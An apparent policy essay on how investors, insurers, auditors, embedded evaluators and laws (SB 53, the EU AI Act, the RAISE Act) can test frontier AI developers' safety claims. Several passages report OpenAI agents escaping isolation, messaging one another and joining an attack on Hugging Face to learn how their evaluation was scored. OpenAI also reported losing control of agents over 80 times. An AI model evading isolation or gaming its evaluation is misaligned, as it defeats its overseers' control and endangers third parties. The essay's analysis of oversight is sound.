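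Statements outside the prospectus don't carry the same liability. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, after the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to have confidence in their safety. This promise sounds firmer than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz takes to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. An investor who felt misled by Amodei's message could still sue for fraud, but would generally have to show that the company knew the message was false or was reckless about its truth.

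### Whether investors reward care

Anthropic priced its initial public offering on 18 November 2026 above its target range of $70 to $78 a share and raised $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), while American share indexes hit seven-month lows.

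Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. Demand for its own shares doesn't prove this, because its revenue for the first nine months of the year had grown from $2.5 billion to $33.2 billion, which is enough to explain the demand without any interest in safety. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and its AI company, xAI, has an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, compared with Anthropic's C+. Investors have therefore funded companies near both ends of the index, though most of SpaceX's value may be unrelated to xAI.

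OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that it will not go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times. If safety is the reason, it affected OpenAI's access to public investors' money. But OpenAI may have other reasons to wait and find safety a convenient explanation. It has no public prospectus, so outsiders can't compare its safety disclosures with Anthropic's.

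Some investors treat safety as a business question. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise immediate doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing. He thought small investors had every reason to question whether they will. Small investors are the least able to do their own checks, and Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for them.

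A better test would track how share prices respond to safety incidents, as Barnett and King did for chemical accidents. Researchers can begin now that Anthropic and SpaceX have public share prices, but they will need many incidents. Even in the years just after Bhopal, an average chemical accident cost other companies only about 1% of their value. Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the opening and close of their first day, so researchers could not distinguish a 1% effect from a single incident from ordinary movement.

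Such a study could find that an incident at one developer hurts them all. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warns of this in its prospectus. If an incident does hurt every developer, a developer would gain little in share price from being more careful than its rivals.

Even perfectly informed investors would care too little about the worst outcomes, because they can lose only what they put in. For example, a shortcut might add $100 billion to the value of a $2 trillion company but create a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $20 trillion. The expected harm is $200 billion. Shareholders would lose at most about $2 trillion in the disaster, an expected loss of roughly $20 billion, so the shortcut leaves them about $80 billion better off on average.

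### How premiums can sort developers

An insurer agrees to pay for some of a developer's accidents, so it has a direct reason to find out how careful the developer is. It can charge careless developers more, refuse to cover particular risks or require safeguards. It also sees claims from many companies, while a customer sees only its own suppliers.

Suppose a policy pays $5 billion after a severe failure. At the failure rates assumed earlier, a careful developer has one such failure every thousand years on average, and a careless developer has one every hundred years. Ignoring the insurer's costs, a fair premium is $5 million a year for the careful developer and $50 million a year for the careless one. The $45 million difference gives developers a reason to be careful if the insurer can tell the two kinds apart.

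If an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, insurance has its own lemons problem. With seven careful developers out of ten, the average premium is $18.5 million, nearly four times the $5 million a careful developer should pay. If careful developers are willing to pay only $10 million, they go without cover, and the insurer has to charge the remaining careless ones $50 million. Because only careless developers buy insurance, the industry may then look more dangerous to insurers than it is.

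To screen out careless developers, an insurer can require safeguards such as restricting access to dangerous capabilities or keeping records of incidents. Meeting these requirements works like a signal because it costs careless developers more than careful ones, who already do most of what the insurer asks. But the insurer has to check compliance, because a careless company can make itself look as good in a questionnaire it fills in itself as in a published safety framework. Required safeguards also help with moral hazard, since a developer otherwise has less reason to prevent accidents when its insurer pays for them.

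Differences in premiums alone may be too small to matter to the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $16.8 billion, so it took in the equivalent of the $45 million difference roughly every six hours. In the earlier boom example, one month's delay cost a developer $1.2 billion. For the difference in premiums to reach $1.2 billion a year, the policy would have to pay about $133 billion after a severe failure.

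### Exclusions and the limits of cover

National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that insurers are already writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary business policies and selling separate AI cover. Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. Older policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers added exclusions, and a specialised market grew to fill the gap.

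A broad AI exclusion removes cover for careful and careless developers alike, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It may still increase pressure for safety indirectly, because a company whose own policy no longer covers AI accidents has more reason to ask its supplier for test results or an indemnity. Specialised cover could distinguish developers better if insurers base the price or terms on evidence about a particular model.

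Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted by the National Law Review, that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. It also says that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all.

Insurance can fall short even when losses are far from catastrophic. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that directors' and officers' insurance is becoming more expensive. This insurance protects a company's leaders when shareholders or others sue them, so the insurer cares whether the prospectus is accurate, but cares much less about a danger that the prospectus properly discloses.

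Losses that happen all at once are also difficult to insure, because insurers rely on customers having accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, and should pay over $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $10 billion. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but a year's premiums would cover only a small part of a $10 billion payout.

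Insurers can limit this danger by capping what they pay, but they then have no financial reason to care how far losses exceed the cap. An insurer with a $1 billion cap loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it will reward a developer for making the disaster less likely, but not for keeping a billion-dollar accident from becoming a trillion-dollar one.

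## How independent auditors and evaluators can check a developer's claims

Most customers, investors and insurers lack the expertise to study a frontier model and the access to question the people who built it. They could rely on an independent auditor or evaluator instead, if it sees enough evidence to judge the developer's claims and has no reason to hide what it finds.

### Model tests, compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

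Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. An evaluator can test directly whether the model gives such help. A compliance reviewer would check whether the developer ran the promised tests on time and acted on the results. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether those tests are good enough to catch a dangerous model, even if the developer runs them all.

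Most outside checks so far have been model tests, by groups such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit.

| | Model test | Compliance review | Adequacy review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | Did the company follow its own framework? | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Who does it | Specialist evaluators | Accounting firms, evaluators or law firms, in proposals | Researchers such as SaferAI |
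| Access needed | The public model, or an unreleased version | Internal documents and staff, sometimes technical systems | The published framework, plus internal evidence for a full judgement |
| What the public sees | Results, often only with the developer's consent | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | Scores or a written critique |

A developer can do well on one check and badly on another. A company that promises almost nothing can easily keep its commitments, and SaferAI's scores for the published frameworks do not show whether anyone followed them. Model tests are also only indirect evidence of a developer's care, because a dangerous model may be well guarded and a careless developer's model may be too weak to do much harm.

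Model tests have technical limits too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to make test results informative about settings the evaluators didn't test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results get less accurate as evaluators move from single models to groups of AI agents.

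### How much a pass should count

Even an imperfect check can help buyers. After the boom in the running example, 8 of the 14 developers are careful, so a buyer who knows nothing else should be 57% confident that a given developer is careful. Suppose an auditor wrongly fails 10% of careful developers and wrongly passes 30% of careless ones. If a developer passes, the buyer's confidence should rise to

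(0.57 × 0.9) / (0.57 × 0.9 + 0.43 × 0.3) ≈ 0.80

If a developer fails the audit, confidence that it is careful should fall to about 16%. Buyers would pay about 92 for the product of a developer that passes, so a careful developer would earn 7 per sale before the cost of the audit, compared with a loss of about 2 without the audit.

How strongly a passing result supports a developer's claims depends on how the developer obtained it. The table assumes that buyers know how developers get their results and that auditors make mistakes independently of one another.

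| How the developer gets a pass | Careful developers that get it | Careless developers that get it | Chance that a developer with a pass is careful | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor, as above | 90% | 30% | 80% | 92.0 |
| One lenient auditor | 95% | 80% | 61% | 84.5 |
| Tries up to three auditors and hides any failures | 99.9% | 66% | 67% | 86.7 |
| Two auditors, with both results public | 81% | 9% | 92% | 96.9 |

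With a lenient auditor, careful developers still can't cover their cost of 85. Much of the information is also lost when a developer tries several auditors and publishes only the best result, whereas publishing every result adds information. But auditors who use similar methods will probably miss the same problems, so a second audit may be worth less than the table suggests.

### The proposal for compliance reviews

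Model testers usually can't tell whether a company kept its promises. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an outside firm could check. They point out that directors, senior managers and many employees may not know either, so a review could inform them as well as the public.

They compare options for each part of a review and combine them into three packages. The Big Four in the table are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

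| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily communications and technical systems |
| Standard | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific controls | A full list of specific controls |
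| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Accounting firms have long experience with compliance work and confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR understand frontier AI but lack that long experience, which is why it makes sense to hire both.

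A control is a specific practice that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If a framework says that the argument for a model's safety must stay accurate after release, the company's controls might be to name two employees to monitor the argument, review possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The reviewer would then check a random selection of such controls. Without specific controls, a reviewer may have to decide what a phrase like "as deemed appropriate" requires, and almost any conduct could pass.

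Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance, partly because employees tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit. Reviews could also reassure rivals. For example, a credible review of each competitor would help Anthropic judge whether its remaining promises to delay apply.

Independent reviews require fees and managers' time, and they create a risk of leaks. The proposal cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Some of these burdens are no lighter for smaller companies, so reviews could strain small developers most. Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or because a record that the company knew about a danger could help someone sue it. Anonymous interviews and whistleblower protections would reduce that problem.

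The minimalist package would do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A careless developer could buy the same review, announce that it had taken place and withhold the result. The comprehensive package would be much harder to imitate, because a company that fell short would have to postpone some of its plans.

Even a strict compliance review leaves the framework's quality open, and third-party certification in the chemical industry had no detectable effect on accidents.

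### What outside reviewers have found

By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to compliance reviews, but such reviews are still rare. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the past year, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's reviews come closer to judging adequacy, because the reports explain why Anthropic considers its risks acceptable.

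METR also spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the data, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

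These figures describe the speed of development, not how careful Anthropic is, but they bear on compliance because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. This was her own reading, and Anthropic has promised a report on where it stands against the policy. Still, her reading shows how an outsider with internal data can question a judgement that a developer would otherwise make alone.

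METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That reason is plausible, but a developer with something to hide could give the same one. METR did at least keep the right to say which important evidence it could not discuss, so readers know where they are relying on its judgement.

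### The investigation after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outsiders (two METR employees and a Redwood researcher) investigated at OpenAI's offices. They were initially allowed two days and eventually got six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Outsiders could hardly have learned any of this by testing the finished model.

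The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The report is therefore more reliable on the main events than on the details.

Access after an incident also comes too late to prevent it, and a developer may never invite investigators if nobody else notices the breach. The agents' actions in July provide only limited evidence of how carefully OpenAI had tested and supervised its other models.

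### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and could spot problems before they cause harm. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to control their own reports, disclose their terms of access, have no other significant business with the developer and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

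Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, didn't meet the condition on other business. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Publication rights were another problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

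On 15 October, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove certain material, such as customer data and some model design details. METR may disclose what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal.

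UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for independent evaluators, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, at the lowest level, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. A statement that Anthropic hosts independent evaluators could therefore refer to quite different arrangements.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

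- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment (whether models do what people intend) and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.

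The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code and training data, but less than an employee can. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or commercial grounds and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

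Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right on the published terms. Mother Jones doubts that the assessments are independent at all, though its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Narrow access can still help evaluators answer a narrow question, such as whether a monitoring system catches deception, but it is much less useful for finding problems that nobody anticipated when writing the contract.

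Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. Two of the three employees whom OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which is the self-censorship that Homewood et al. warned about.

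### Why an auditor might be lenient

An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. Suppose an auditor makes a $1 million profit from auditing a developer and would lose that profit by failing the developer. A false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $10 million in other business. The expected loss from a false pass is $500,000, so the auditor makes more money by giving one. If someone else re-checked a fifth of its audits without warning and always caught a false pass, the expected loss would be at least $2 million, and the auditor would do better to report honestly.

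An auditor's concern for its reputation deters false reports only if somebody is likely to discover them. Small auditors face extra pressure to report favorably when one developer provides much of their income, and a firm that also sells consulting to the developer risks losing that work as well as the audit fee.

METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for its study of research speed, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR still needs developers to give it access, and an evaluator could soften its conclusions to keep that access, much as it might to keep a fee.

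### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution each year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that changed the audit system for some plants and compared the results.

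Under the old system, plants chose and paid their auditors, although the rules looked strict. The regulator could revoke dishonest auditors' licences, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. The average payment that plants reported was about 24,000 rupees. This was less than a proper audit would usually have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

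The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
- A separate technical agency re-checked 20% of readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

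Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious. The new system cut the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained in comparisons of the same auditor's reports across the two groups, so better auditors replacing worse ones can't explain it. In the terms used for developers, the problem was moral hazard more than adverse selection, and changing the incentives largely fixed it.

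Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think plants responded because the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, would now receive more accurate reports. The new system achieved more than the chemical industry's certification did, perhaps because a regulator could act on what the auditors found.

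The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Copying only random assignment, or only central payment, might achieve much less.

AI developers could pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators, but this system would be hard to run because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model. One proposal that Reuters describes would also bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would leave fewer evaluators to assign and make developers harder to compare. Re-checking an evaluator's findings is also harder because danger has no standard unit of measurement. A second team could repeat a model test, but two teams might reasonably disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

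### Rewarding auditors for preventing harm

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how paying an auditor for each problem it finds can fail as a way to reward honesty. The paper models a regulatory market, in which the government sets safety targets and every AI company must use a licensed private regulator to show that it meets them.

Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good vetting. In the main example, good vetting requires an investment of 1 unit and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while poor vetting requires no investment and catches none. Companies can see which kind of vetting they face. Over an important range of risks, they behave safely if the vetting is good and take shortcuts if it is poor.

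Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies. A regulator that invests in good vetting deters its companies from unsafe conduct, so it earns no bounty and loses 1. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to taking shortcuts. The government could instead pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct.

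| Regulator's profit when companies respond to its vetting | Good vetting | Poor vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 |
| Payment unless it misses unsafe conduct | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the second scheme, good vetting is profitable for a regulator as long as the payment is larger than the extra cost of vetting well. But good vetting can be hard to establish if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, because a regulator then has to catch both of two competing companies to keep its payment. Good vetting catches both only 36% of the time, so the regulator loses about 0.57 on average and may give up. Regulators can also grow complacent after companies have behaved safely for a long time. Stricter vetting isn't always better in the model, because it can slow companies down when the danger is low.

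The model matches companies with regulators, so it doesn't account for careless developers looking for the most lenient one. It also requires a government that can discover what a regulator missed. At the failure rates assumed earlier, a careless developer has a severe failure only once a century, so a lax regulator could collect its payments for decades before a disaster exposed it. The government would need to re-check some of the regulator's work without warning, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

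## How laws can screen developers and make their promises enforceable

A government can demand records from a developer that would never hire an auditor. It can also require developers to disclose what they know, fine them for breaking promises, set minimum standards or make them pay for the harm they cause. The table shows the main measures in early December 2026. The thresholds are numbers of calculations used to train a model.

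| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, and others the European Commission designates | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
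| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | A published framework that the developer must follow, and incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
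| FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Developers above 10^26 operations | Under revision | Under revision | Not passed |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Voluntary |

### How silence can reveal bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the earlier argument that sellers who stay silent look bad in 1981. Suppose the products of five developers are worth 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60 to a buyer who knows how safe they are, and each developer can prove its quality at no cost. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, 80, so the developers at 100 and 90 disclose. The remaining three average 70, so the one at 80 discloses, and then the one at 70 does too. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only the worst developer stays silent, and buyers can infer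 that its product is worth 60.

Unravelling can stop early if disclosure is expensive. If proving quality costs 12, perhaps because it exposes trade secrets, the developers at 100 and 90 still disclose. The developer at 80 would keep only 68 by disclosing, less than the 70 it gets by staying silent. It and the two developers below it therefore stay silent, and buyers can't tell the three apart.

Developers can also withhold bad results if buyers can't tell whether a silent developer has tested its model. Suppose 70% of models are safe and worth 100, the rest are worth 60, and half of all developers haven't tested theirs. Developers with good results publish them, so the silent ones have either bad results or none, and their models are worth about 81.5 on average. A developer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and charge about 81.5 instead of 60.

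A law that requires disclosure but no testing would not solve this second problem. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company says it learned that it had lost control of its agents in July only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Until then, OpenAI could not have disclosed the incident.

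Unravelling also depends on buyers caring about what they learn. If the harm falls on other people, buyers may pay as much to a developer that withholds safety information as to one that discloses it.

### What California requires developers to publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

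These reports make developers easier to compare, but each company still decides much of what to test. The act requires developers to summarise the assessments they conduct under their own frameworks, so a company that plans few tests has few results to report.

The public never sees some of the most useful information. Large developers send the state a confidential summary, usually every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish an annual incident report, but it will contain only anonymous, combined information. That could show whether the industry is having more accidents, but it won't help a customer choose between two developers.

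The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It mainly covers death, injury or harm from a catastrophe, which the act defines as killing or seriously hurting more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack caused no known injuries, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it under this act. Lawmakers narrowed the definition when they amended the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

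### The price of breaking a framework

SB 53 makes voluntary promises partly enforceable. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for a leading developer. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much revenue roughly every eight minutes. In the earlier example, where keeping a promise means a three-month delay costing $3.6 billion, breaking the promise would become unprofitable only after 3,600 violations at the maximum fine. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, which would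 still have been too small.

A larger fine would also punish developers for making specific promises. Suppose a careful developer makes 40 firm promises and accidentally breaks two, while a careless one makes two and breaks one. If the state finds every violation and imposes the maximum fine, the careful developer pays $2 million and the careless one pays $1 million. The careless developer could avoid the fine entirely by writing that it "may consider" each safeguard.

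The $1 million fine gives developers little reason either to keep their promises or to make them vaguer. A $1 billion fine would give them much more reason to do both. A large fine therefore works best if the law also specifies what a framework must promise. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but sets no minimum level of safety for any of them.

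Developers can also rewrite their promises, but they must publish the new framework and their reasons within 30 days of a material change. This requirement stops them from making the change quietly. However, a company could still weaken a commitment shortly before it would delay a release, and publish the change after the release.

The act may work better through employees than through fines. It protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and lets them sue over retaliation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. But lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, so a developer could leave some of the people who know about its problems unprotected by hiring them as contractors.

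### Misleading claims about safety

Governments can also use general consumer law against false safety claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026, it sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

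An investigation like the FTC's into Anthropic and OpenAI could compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew, which outsiders can rarely do. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

The law against deception does more to stop lies than to make companies careful. A developer that promises little gives the FTC few claims to test. The agency also generally can't fine a company under this law for a first deceptive claim. It usually has to obtain an order before it can seek penalties, and then only if the company violates that order.

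California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The two claims use laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to many kinds of business. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

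California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). With two named defendants, 200 violations would total $1 million, the same as one maximum fine under SB 53. If the court counted every misled customer as a separate violation, a million customers would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, and a court order to change its testing could matter more than the money.

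OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint also cites OpenAI's statement that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A high self-reported count may partly reflect closer monitoring. But the attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, so the company may have been less open than its disclosure of that count suggests.

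### Minimum standards in the European Union

A minimum standard applies whatever a developer has promised. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The delays that the EU agreed in 2026 apply to other parts of the act, which cover high-risk uses of AI such as hiring.

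Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires a risk management framework that meets specified criteria, and signatories must give that framework to the EU's AI Office. A company therefore can't present whatever document it likes as its framework, which it could do at the Paris summit.

The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is still weak evidence of how careful a company is, because Mistral and xAI both scored lower than Meta in the Future of Life Institute's index. Meta still has to show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties under the act.

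The EU bases its fines on the previous year's turnover, so they grow with the company but lag behind its growth in a boom. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue in the first nine months of the year was $75 million in 2025 and about $1 billion in 2026. If delay costs $1.2 billion a month, as assumed earlier, $75 million is less than the cost of two days of delay.

The Commission's power to restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, because losing European customers for several months could cost a developer far more. The standard itself is the weak point because safeguards are so hard to measure. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the AI Office's expertise and its willingness to challenge a developer's judgement.

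### Compulsory audits and the White House Accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reports. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. An office with its own staff could learn to spot a weak framework, but a prosecutor who brings a case every few years may never learn to do so.

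Neither state act makes every large developer hire an independent auditor. California came close to requiring this in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or 30% for later violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53.

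California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies that would certify AI models under state supervision, with some legal protection for certified developers. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, introduced in California the same year, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. These measures could help customers avoid bad auditors but would not affect developers that hire none.

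Legislators also have to decide what an audit should measure and who should pay for it. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, said lawmakers there were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The same article quotes Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, who wants objective standards first.

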